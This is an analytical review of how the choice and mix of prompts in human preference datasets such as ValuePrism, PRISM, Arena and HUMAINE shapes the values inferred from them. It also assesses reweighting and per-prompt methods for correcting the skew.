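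Sorensen and colleagues print ten situations written by members of the public, drawn at random from one part of ValuePrism. Three read like jokes: high-fiving someone because their dog has died, showing a picture to a blind child, and stealing candy from a baby. Others are ordinary, such as giving a friend money for his birthday. Three out of ten is compatible with a true share anywhere from 7% to 65%. Another reader might also count the jokes differently, since the person who wrote about the blind child, for example, may have been serious.

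Arena's visitors sometimes prefer a joking response, but that doesn't show how often people write joking prompts. To measure this, researchers would need several people to rate a random sample of prompts for humor, ideally without knowing which site each came from. They would also need a baseline for how often people joke in ordinary life, since some share of humorous prompts would be representative.

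Humor could affect the votes as well as the topics. Bauman and colleagues suspect that amused readers partly disengage from the moral question. In a related demonstration, they asked people how uncomfortable they would be with someone who disagreed with them about a trolley problem. People with strong moral convictions about the case felt more discomfort only if they found the scenario fairly realistic, which most participants did not. If joke prompts work the same way, people may choose a response without caring much about the values involved.

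A dilemma can be unrealistic without being funny, and the two qualities may affect people differently. In another survey, Bauman and colleagues had 223 people rate the realism of several scenarios on a seven-point scale. The footbridge dilemma averaged 3.5 and the switch dilemma 3.9, both much lower than short scenarios about abortion and gay marriage. An older dilemma, about a man who considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife, scored between these two groups. By this measure, some of the most provocative subjects are also among the most realistic, so removing provocative prompts to make a dataset more realistic could have the opposite effect.

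### Familiar subjects and new ones

If authors favoured novelty, their prompts should seldom share subjects. In ValuePrism, the largest group of situations by far, with 732, was about stealing bread, a stock moral example that Li and colleagues also used in their experiment on eliciting preferences. That was nearly 11 times the number of trolley problems. Arena's visitors also repeatedly asked models to count the letters in "strawberry".

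The trolley problem isn't new to many people either. When Bauman and colleagues showed the switch and footbridge versions to 70 psychology undergraduates, 64% recognised the first and 39% the second, though neither their courses nor earlier studies in that subject pool had used them. Another study they cite found that 30% of Mechanical Turk workers knew the switch version, rising to 85% among the most active 1%. Someone who types a trolley problem into a chatbot may therefore be choosing it because it is well known.

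Provocative material may be especially repetitive. Sorensen and colleagues measured variety by dividing the number of different word sequences by the length of the dataset. When they limited toxic and explicit entries to 5%, the score rose from 0.23 to 0.36 for two-word sequences and from 0.54 to 0.67 for three-word sequences, so the entries they cut must have been less varied than those that replaced them. Favouring provocative topics could therefore make a dataset less novel, which is a good reason to treat provocation and novelty separately.

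These examples don't rule out a taste for novelty. Nearly every situation in ValuePrism has its own wording, and some are very strange. One is about turning trusted knights into eternal servants to save a kingdom, and another is about opening the refrigerator without apologising. Repeated subjects are also easier to notice than unusual ones, because a program that groups similar prompts will list only the repeated ones.

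For the same reason, the 30% of PRISM prompts that fitted no topic are not a measure of novelty. A question about a rare model of boiler might fall outside every group even though it is mundane, while an original argument about abortion would be grouped with the familiar ones. HH-RLHF cannot show whether prompt authors favour novelty either, because its creators discouraged repetition.

A proper test would also have to specify for whom a prompt is novel. The trolley problem could be common in the dataset but new to an author who has just come across it. A farmer might ask a routine question about sheep dip that is rare in the dataset. The hypothesis seems to mean that people prefer situations unlike those they usually meet. Testing this would require asking authors how often they meet the situations they write about, and neither PRISM's topics nor ValuePrism's groups contain that information.

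### Whether the site or the author produces the skew

Prompts may be provocative because of the site that collected them. HH-RLHF's workers wrote harmful requests because the researchers asked them to. PRISM is better evidence because each person wrote prompts under several different instructions, so differences between people can't explain why the topics changed.

Visitors to Delphi's site also had reasons to be provocative. Some may have wanted to find a case where its moral judgment would be wrong, and extreme cases are an obvious place to start. Others may have wanted an audience. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reports that social media users began posting their inputs and Delphi's outputs almost as soon as the site opened, on 14 October 2021. Someone hoping for an audience would have more reason to ask about genocide than about a birthday present. These motives are plausible,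 but nobody asked the visitors why they submitted such cases.

Visitors may also have copied the researchers' examples. Jiang and colleagues illustrated Delphi's abilities with "killing a bear" and "ignoring a phone call", and both appear among ValuePrism's ten largest groups. It is unlikely that 68 people independently chose to ask about killing a bear. The examples could have added mundane situations as well as striking ones, since few people would otherwise ask a machine whether they may ignore a phone call.

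But the site can't explain everything, because visitors submitted a great deal of sexually explicit material that Delphi's examples did not call for. Some people evidently like to provoke when they can do so anonymously and without consequences. We don't know how many, because a few persistent visitors could have written much of the material. People who visit a site to test a moral machine may also differ from those who use a chatbot for everyday tasks.

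The Moral Machine shows how much a site can contribute. Edmond Awad and colleagues built it to find out how people think self-driving cars should act when a fatal accident is unavoidable. Visitors saw two possible outcomes and chose which group of people or animals the car should spare. The site collected about 40 million decisions from more than 2 million people, and the researchers published the results in 2018.

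That turnout shows that many people will volunteer to judge striking dilemmas, but not that they would write them, because the site composed every scenario. There was also no equally famous site about everyday dilemmas, such as whether to flatter a friend, and one might have drawn as many visitors.

The choices offered to visitors led to a dispute about whether the site had produced some of the preferences it reported. Visitors had to sacrifice one group or the other, and the results suggested that people wanted cars to favor women over men, the young over the old and high-status people over low-status ones. Bigman and Gray (2020) argue in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this format concealed a wish for equal treatment. They randomly assigned 2,352 people in the United States and Britain to either a forced choice or a version that also let them choose to treat both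 groups equally.

When forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women. When equal treatment was also an option, 97.9% chose it. If the remaining 2.1% would all have saved women when forced to choose, then so would about 87% of those who favored equality. The forced question therefore mostly measured a tie-breaker that people did not want cars to use.

In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's article, Awad and colleagues point out that the wording made equality attractive, because the first two options mentioned killing while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. Bigman and Gray could just as accurately have described the third option as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. They had anticipated part of this objection with a second study, in which the third option was to decide who lives and who dies without considering personal features. Support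 for equality fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

Awad and colleagues also released data from 585,531 visitors who had adjusted sliders to show how much each feature should count, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. The slider settings confirmed strong preferences for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and pedestrians who cross legally. For gender and fitness, where the original choices had shown only weak preferences, the most common setting was equal treatment. The settings clearly conflicted with the choices only on social status, where visitors had favored high-status people in their choices but favored treating everyone alike when they set the sliders.

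Each slider started at a position estimated from the visitor's own forced choices, which may have influenced where the visitor left it, so the sliders are not an independent check. Awad and colleagues found a similar pattern among people who had moved the relevant slider, but they may have moved it only a little. The two sides still disagree about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, whereas the slider settings clearly favored the young.

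Preference datasets can have the same weakness when they don't let people declare a tie. The site can therefore influence both the subjects people raise and the values their choices appear to show.

To separate the site's influence from people's tastes, researchers could randomly assign half the participants to write prompts privately and half to write them on a page with a button for sharing the result. Everyone would receive only the open invitation, so nobody would save a controversial subject for later, and nobody would see examples. Raters who didn't know which condition each prompt came from would score it for provocation, humor and whether it described an everyday dilemma. Participants would say how familiar the situation was to them.

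If people who could share their results wrote more provocative prompts than people who couldn't, that would suggest that the site was contributing to the difference. With one prompt per person, detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 680 people in each group. If provocative prompts were common even in private, the researchers would still have to compare their frequency with how often the same people encountered provocative situations in life.

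## Does the mix of prompts change the values inferred, and can reweighting correct it?

A skewed mix of prompts is a problem only if a different mix would have led to different conclusions. PRISM's model rankings changed depending on the invitation participants received, and Arena's rankings differ between topics, but both results are about which models people prefer. People could prefer different models on different topics and still weigh honesty against kindness the same way. Evidence about values has to come from what people judged on each topic and why.

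### Ties on trust in HUMAINE

Petrova and colleagues let HUMAINE's 23,404 participants choose their own topics, then asked them to compare two models on four qualities and name an overall winner. One quality, "trust, ethics and safety", covers how reliable, transparent, ethical and safe a model seemed. Participants called a tie 65% of the time on this quality, but only 10% of the time on the overall winner.

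Part of that gap is unsurprising, because participants can choose an overall winner based on any difference. The other single qualities are a fairer comparison, and trust stands out among them too. Depending on age group, participants declared a tie 17% to 20% of the time on communication style and 32% to 39% of the time on task performance.

The researchers had GPT-4.1 classify the conversations, which covered 41 subjects. The most common were health (12.9%), sports (8.8%), technology (8.1%) and cooking (7.6%). But 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information, while 10.5% sought personal advice and 2.2% sought help with a decision. A dataset can therefore cover many subjects but few kinds of task, and answers to a question such as who won a football match are unlikely to show ethical differences between models.

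Petrova and colleagues suggest that the ties arose either because the models have become alike on safety or because the set-up makes safety hard to assess. They lean towards the second explanation, suggesting that conversations on topics users choose don't consistently bring out qualities like safety. They recommend special scenarios, such as sensitive subjects and high-stakes advice, which amounts to a case for designed prompts. But their overall tie rates fit either explanation, and their statistical model can't separate the two because it gives each quality a single tendency to tie, $\nu$, for all topics.

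Tie rates by topic could show whether the models or the topics explain the ties on trust. If the models are alike on safety, people should rate them as tied on trust about as often when asking about medicines as when asking about football. If the topics are responsible, ties should be much rarer on medicines. Suppose, for illustration, that sensitive subjects make up a fifth of conversations, and that people rate models as tied on trust 30% of the time on those subjects and 74% on others. The overall rate would be 65%, as in HUMAINE. If sensitive subjects made up three-fifths of conversations instead, the overall rate would fall to 48%, even with the same models and judges.

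HUMAINE is large enough for this test. Its 119,890 judgments come from about 24,000 comparisons. About 3,100 of those comparisons should concern health, which is enough to estimate a tie rate to within 2 percentage points. The researchers have published the judgments with labels describing each conversation.

Older participants call ties more often and may also ask more about their health, so an analyst should compare tie rates across topics within an age group or, better, within the same person. People may also call a tie because they can't tell which answer to trust. Someone who asks about a drug's side effects usually doesn't know them, so a high tie rate on health wouldn't prove that the models gave equally safe advice. Doctors could read a sample of the pairs and mark those where one answer was safer. If participants had called some of the marked pairs ties, those ties would have hidden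 differences between the models.

### When trust and the overall choice disagree

*The State of HUMAINE*, an update from Prolific, the company behind the project, covers data up to June 2026, when the study had 51 models and 23,707 participants. It sorts 48,864 votes with a clear overall winner by whether ratings on the four qualities agreed with that choice. In about 42% of votes, nearly all the qualities favored the winner. In another 41%, some qualities favored the winner and the rest were tied. In the remaining 17%, the person rated the losing model higher on at least one quality, which Prolific calls a flip.

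A flip on trust records a value trade-off because the person chose one model despite judging the other more trustworthy. These flips clustered in conversations about health, law, relationships and religion. People evidently saw differences in trustworthiness on those subjects, which is evidence against the models having become alike everywhere. The clustering also suggests that a dataset with more conversations about sports and fewer about relationships would contain fewer trade-offs involving trust.

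However, we can't infer how often people call a tie from where flips cluster. Trust could flip more often on health questions even if most people still called it a tie. The people who raise these subjects may also judge differently from others. Prolific found that someone who had shown one pattern of judgment was 2.7 times as likely as chance to show it again, on other topics and with other models. If people who care a lot about trust also tend to ask about law and religion, part of the clustering comes from those people rather than the subjects.

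A single factor accounts for 65% of the variation in participants' five ratings. Prolific attributes this to a halo effect, in which people form one general impression that influences each specific judgment. When someone names the same model as the overall winner and the more trustworthy one, the trust rating may therefore add little information. Flips, where the two choices differ, are more informative because the person's judgment of trust departed from their general impression.

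### Which values three training datasets contain

*Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant and colleagues, 2024) took an earlier and more direct approach, labelling the values in three training datasets that are now old. These were HH-RLHF, a set of instructions that GPT-4 had answered, and OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, which pairs questions with answers from a model that could browse the web.

They built a list of seven values from 120 articles in journals of ethics and related fields. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 HH-RLHF conversations with one value each. They agreed closely on a trial batch of 200, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The researchers used these labels to train RoBERTa, a small language model, to label everything else.

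| Value | HH-RLHF, preferred | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | GPT-4 instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Knowledge and information together make up 66% to 93% of each of the three datasets, and justice is the rarest value in all of them. HH-RLHF still has roughly 3,000 pairs labelled as justice, which is plenty for estimating a preference if the responses differ. WebGPT has only about eight such texts, and a classifier that is wrong at least 16% of the time could easily have produced that many by mistake.

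Even the share of "justice" in HH-RLHF depends on what its creators asked for. Obi and colleagues illustrate justice with a user who wants to buy a slave and another who sees no reason not to hit a dog. These messages look like they came from the harmful-request task, so the dataset would probably contain less "justice" if its creators had assigned that task less often.

The labels describe what conversations are about more than what people prefer. A question about which branch of the US military is largest is labeled wisdom and knowledge, although it doesn't involve a choice between knowledge and another value. The preferred and rejected texts have almost identical shares of each label, as expected if the labels mostly reflect the prompt, which is the same in both. The classifier also processed at most 128 tokens (word fragments) of each text, which may have left out the response that people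 were judging in long conversations.

Each text gets only one label, so the labels can't record a conflict between two values. The classifier was weakest on empathy and well-being, the values most relevant to the friend with the bad novel. Obi and colleagues also acknowledge that their list of values is mainly Western. Their study is therefore reasonable evidence that the prompts in these datasets seldom raised justice, but it can't show how people weighed justice when a prompt did raise it.

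### What a model learns from Arena's prompts

If the mix of prompts shapes what a dataset teaches, a model trained on one mix should improve most on prompts like the ones in that mix. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested this with Arena data in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them work at Cohere, a company whose models compete on Arena. The team trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model for the same number of steps, changing only the share of training data from Arena. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covers instruction following, several languages, maths and code.

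They then tested each copy on two benchmarks, ArenaHard and MMLU. ArenaHard has 500 difficult English prompts from Arena's users, and GPT-4o judged whether the copy's answer was better than that of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
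| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, far beyond what chance could produce with 500 prompts, while knowledge scores fell slightly. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to Arena. They also found that Arena's users repeat prompts, which likely contributed to the gains because training on one month's prompts helps a model answer the next month's. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates from each month's prompts between November 2024 and April 2025 cut the total by 20% on average.

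The table isn't enough to show overfitting. MMLU scores didn't fall steadily as the Arena share rose, and the copy with the most Arena data lost only 0.6 points. MMLU is also a multiple-choice test that doesn't measure tone, tact or frankness, so a model could have learned something general about what people like without scoring any higher. To find out whether what the models learned carries over to other people's questions, researchers would need to test the three copies on open-ended prompts from another source, such as PRISM, and have people judge the answers. The experiment changed both the prompts and the responses in the training data, so it can't isolate the effect of the prompts.

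### Twenty-one reasons that recur across topics

*Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) provides the best evidence that the mix of prompts hardly matters. It argues that a short list of reasons explains most choices, whatever the topic. If so, a dataset full of programming questions could still reveal most of what people want from an answer about grief.

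The researchers started with 33,000 Arena conversations and kept the 18,319 that were in English, had a single turn and didn't end in a tie. For each conversation, they gave GPT-4o the prompt, both responses and the user's choice, and had it suggest reasons for that choice. This produced 4,469 distinct reasons. GPT-4o merged similar ones into 230 categories, and the researchers kept the 21 that applied to at least 1% of the conversations. By their count, these 21 cover more than 89% of the preferences.

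A second figure comes from 50 raters, who each saw 20 pairs of responses and ticked the reasons why most people would prefer the winner. They could choose from five specific reasons and "other reason(s)", which they ticked only 8.35% of the time. The researchers infer that the categories cover over 90% of real preferences. Raters also picked reasons from the right category more often than random reasons, even when both came from the same topic, so the categories seem meaningful across topics.

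The 90% figure is less reliable than it sounds. The raters were explaining other people's choices, and someone offered five reasons may tick a plausible one without thinking of a better one that isn't listed. People did the same in experiments on survey questions, where few gave an answer outside the list they had heard.

A bigger limitation is what the categories describe. These are the six most common, followed by the four that come closest to concern for other people:

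| Category | Share of conversations | Examples of what it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 48.2% | Clear organisation |
| Thoroughness | 39.2% | Detail |
| Accuracy | 28.5% | Precision |
| Conciseness | 15.3% | Simple language |
| Relevance | 15.1% | Relevance to the question |
| Engagement | 11.2% | Enthusiasm |
| Diversity | 3.2% | Acknowledging diverse perspectives |
| Comprehension | 3.1% | Empathy |
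| Helpfulness | 1.7% | Community support |
| Environment | 1.3% | Tone and reassurance |

Most of the 21 describe style, and a few, such as accuracy, describe quality. None is called honesty, fairness or loyalty. This is to be expected, because the researchers asked GPT-4o for the "most likely stylistic reason(s)" behind each choice. If a user preferred frank advice about a friend's novel, GPT-4o might have recorded the reason as clarity.

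The 1% threshold would also remove most rare values, because a reason had to apply to about 183 conversations to stay on the list. It would drop a value that decided 150 choices, even though 150 comparisons are enough to tell a 60% win rate from an even split.

Even for style, the same categories can recur across topics but differ in importance. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that humor and engagement hardly matter to people asking about computer science but matter much more in the arts and humanities. An estimate of humor's importance based on programming questions would therefore be wrong for poetry. Their study is good evidence that people describe good answers in similar terms across Arena's topics, but not that they give those qualities the same weight. It provides very little evidence about moral values.

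Researchers could repeat the study, but ask GPT-4o for moral reasons, lower the threshold, and use prompts from several datasets. If the same values appeared with similar weights in prompts about recipes, job advice and family quarrels, the mix of prompts would matter much less than critics suppose.

### How reweighting works

When the mix does matter, the obvious remedy is reweighting. If topic $t$ makes up a share $p_t$ of the dataset and should make up a share $q_t$, each comparison on that topic gets the weight

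$$w_t = \frac{q_t}{p_t}$$

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies the same ratio to reward models. The ratio multiplies each example's contribution to the training error, so mistakes on underrepresented examples count more during training.

Reweighting has a cost, because an estimate that leans heavily on a few comparisons inherits their noise. A standard formula expresses the loss as an effective sample size, the number of equally weighted comparisons that would give the same precision:

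$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Take the 135,634 Arena judgments from 2025, of which 1,158, or 0.85%, concerned political and historical disputes. Suppose a researcher wants disputes to count for 10%. Each dispute gets a weight of 11.7, and every other comparison gets about 0.91. The effective sample falls to about 68,000, half the original. More ambitious targets cost much more:

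| Target share for disputes | Weight on each dispute | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (no change) | 1 | 135,634 |
| 5% | 5.9 | 113,000 |
| 10% | 11.7 | 68,000 |
| 25% | 29.3 | 17,000 |
| 50% | 58.6 | 4,600 |

For an overall average, 68,000 comparisons are still plenty. But the researcher presumably gave disputes more weight to learn about disputes, and the weights don't change estimates within that topic, which still rest on the same 1,158 prompts. With a win rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points whether each prompt counts once or 11.7 times. Only 81 of the prompts can be used to study whether visitors want a chatbot to take sides, and reweighting can't add more.

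The correction may also be smaller than the weights suggest. If visitors preferred the more cautious response 60% of the time on disputes and 45% of the time on everything else, raising the share of disputes from 0.85% to 10% would move the overall figure from 45.1% to 46.5%. Reporting the 60% and the 45% separately is more informative than reporting either average.

Raising every weight to a power between 0 and 1 can limit the noise by pulling the weights closer together. Taking square roots, for example, reduces the ratio between the two weights from 12.9 to 3.6 and brings the effective sample back to about 129,000. But disputes then count for only 3% of the total instead of 10%, so the researcher gains precision but loses most of the correction.

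### What the weights assume

Researchers can't reweight a topic with no prompts, because $p_t$ is zero. They have to collect new comparisons, for example with designed prompts.

Reweighting also assumes that the prompts within each topic resemble the ones the researcher wants. Suppose a dataset contains 50 prompts about friendship, and 40 of them concern a friend who has committed a crime. If the researcher gives friendship ten times the weight, crime still accounts for 80% of the topic, and prompts about telling a friend an unwelcome truth about their novel are still rare within it. Narrower topics would help, but each would contain fewer prompts and need more extreme weights.

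A prompt's subject may be the wrong thing to balance. In Community Alignment, people appeared to dislike sustainability, probably in large part because responses raised it where it was irrelevant. Separating the prompts where sustainability was relevant from the rest could remove that error, but balancing fashion prompts against web design prompts wouldn't.

HUMAINE's leaderboard reweights participants by age, ethnicity and politics to match the US and UK censuses. Reweighting prompts has no comparable target, because no census counts how many conversations people have about sport or how many conflicts they face between honesty and kindness. Neither kind of reweighting adds the views of people who never raise a topic.

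### Weights learned from a target sample

Researchers don't have to define topics if they have a sample of the comparisons they care about. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) use such a sample to compute the weights. They give every training comparison a weight of 1, train a reward model, and calculate how a small change in each weight would have changed the model's errors on the target sample. They then adjust the weights to reduce those errors and repeat the process.

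They tried this on 155,577 human preferences from Arena, with a target of 6,796 comparisons in maths, science and coding. On another 6,796 comparisons not used in the procedure, reweighting reduced the reward model's average error from 0.6631 to 0.5572. Random guessing would give an error of 0.693, so the unweighted model had learned almost nothing useful for these subjects. The probability the reward model typically gave to the recorded choice rose from about 52% to 57%.

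Some of that gain could come from access to good target data. To check, the researchers fixed the number of target comparisons and varied how they split them between setting the weights and ordinary training. Using 250 to set the weights and the rest for training gave lower errors than using all of them for training, so the weights themselves helped. A simple rule learned from one part of the Arena data also worked on held-out comparisons and with larger reward models.

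Learned weights have a drawback for studying values. They can favor individual votes that agree with the target sample, whereas a topic weight applies equally to every vote on that topic. In the science experiment, the target choices came from qualified annotators or automatic checks of the answer, so favoring Arena votes that agreed with them was sensible. But suppose the target consisted of 3,000 choices about friendship made by people who prize frankness. The procedure could raise the weight of votes for frank responses on any subject, and the resulting reward model would reflect the values of the people who made those choices instead of the Arena public's. A researcher would therefore need a trustworthy sample of people's values before using this method to correct an estimate of them.

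### Rankings for a particular prompt

Another approach is to estimate a separate result for each prompt instead of averaging over them. In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) start from the difficulty of ranking models on rare topics. Questions about SQL, a database language, make up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts, and a stable ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so Arena would have to collect close to a million votes in total to rank models on SQL alone.

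Their solution is a language model that takes a prompt, written $z$, and outputs a score for every model on the leaderboard. The Bradley-Terry formula still converts scores into predicted win rates, but both now depend on the prompt.

They trained it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes covering 130 models. To rank models for any mix of prompts, they average these predicted win rates over the mix and fit one ordinary leaderboard to the result. The mix could be a company's customer questions or one person's chat history. Nobody has to vote on those prompts, because the system predicts the results from votes on similar prompts.

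Averaging over 100 to 250 prompts from a category produced a ranking close to the one that would otherwise take thousands. The researchers also built a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score. In January 2025 it reached the top of Arena with 1,389 points, 25 more than the best single model it could choose from. The router also beat every model in its pool on LiveBench, a test of 1,000 questions with objective answers.

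The small number of prompts is less of an advantage than it seems. Frick and colleagues tested the system on maths and on prompts in Chinese, both common on Arena, so it had already learned from many votes on them. It can also output a ranking for a subject no visitor has raised, but only by extrapolating. LiveBench shows that extrapolation can work for questions with correct answers. Advice about a friend's novel has no correct answer to check against, so a poor prediction would be harder to notice.

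The system also ranks models rather than measuring values, but it could be adapted because the same approach works with other statistical formulas. Instead of a score for each model, it could output the weight on honesty, $\beta(z)$, for each prompt. This would show whether people value honesty more in a medical question than in a message to a friend. One version already estimates how likely a tie is on each prompt, and applying it to HUMAINE's trust ratings would be a good way to compare tie rates by topic. But where the responses never differ on honesty, the data contain no information about $\beta(z)$, and the system's estimate would depend entirely on what it had learned from other prompts.

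### Who should choose the target

Every method so far requires someone to decide which mix of prompts is right. An ordinary leaderboard counts each prompt equally, which leaves that decision to the people who submit the most prompts. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) simulates what happens when developers optimize for such ratings. In the simulation, each new model improved most at the skill that existing prompts tested most often, and the models' skills became less varied over time.

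Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose using game theory to set the weights. They treat evaluation as a game in which one player picks prompts and two others pick models. The prompt player earns more when the two models' answers differ in quality, and the ratings come from an equilibrium, where no player could do better by switching. They designed the calculation so that copies of a prompt don't add weight. If a collection holds one copy of one prompt and ten of another, a simple average gives the copied prompt 91% of the weight. Their method starts from an even split between the two, however many copies there are.

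This is a good defence against people who flood a site with one question and against Arena's many duplicates, but it is less suited to studying values. If a thousand people ask how to care for an ageing parent, the repetition shows how common the problem is, and a method that ignores copies discards that information. The game also rewards prompts that separate strong models from weak ones, and these aren't necessarily the prompts that matter most to people.

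The right target mix of prompts depends on what the estimate is for. A company tuning a chatbot for its customers can reasonably use its own logs. A researcher who wants to describe how people weigh honesty in life needs to know how often different situations come up, perhaps from a study that interrupts people at random moments. Someone worried about serious harm might give extra weight to rare medical or legal questions. The public could also vote on which prompts matter, as in a wiki survey. None of these targets is neutral, and people who agree about the data could still disagree about which to use.

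They can at least find out whether the disagreement matters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people choose the franker response 70% of the time on technical questions, 60% on health and 40% on relationships:

| Target mix | Technical | Health | Relationships | Franker response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A site popular with programmers | 80% | 15% | 5% | 67% |
| A general chatbot | 50% | 35% | 15% | 62% |
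| Conflicts in daily life | 10% | 20% | 70% | 47% |

The first two mixes give nearly the same answer, so the choice between them matters little for a developer, but the third reverses that answer. Publishing the three topic estimates, with the number of comparisons behind each, would let readers apply whichever mix they think is right. It would also show them when the relationships estimate rests on too few comparisons for any reweighting to make it reliable.
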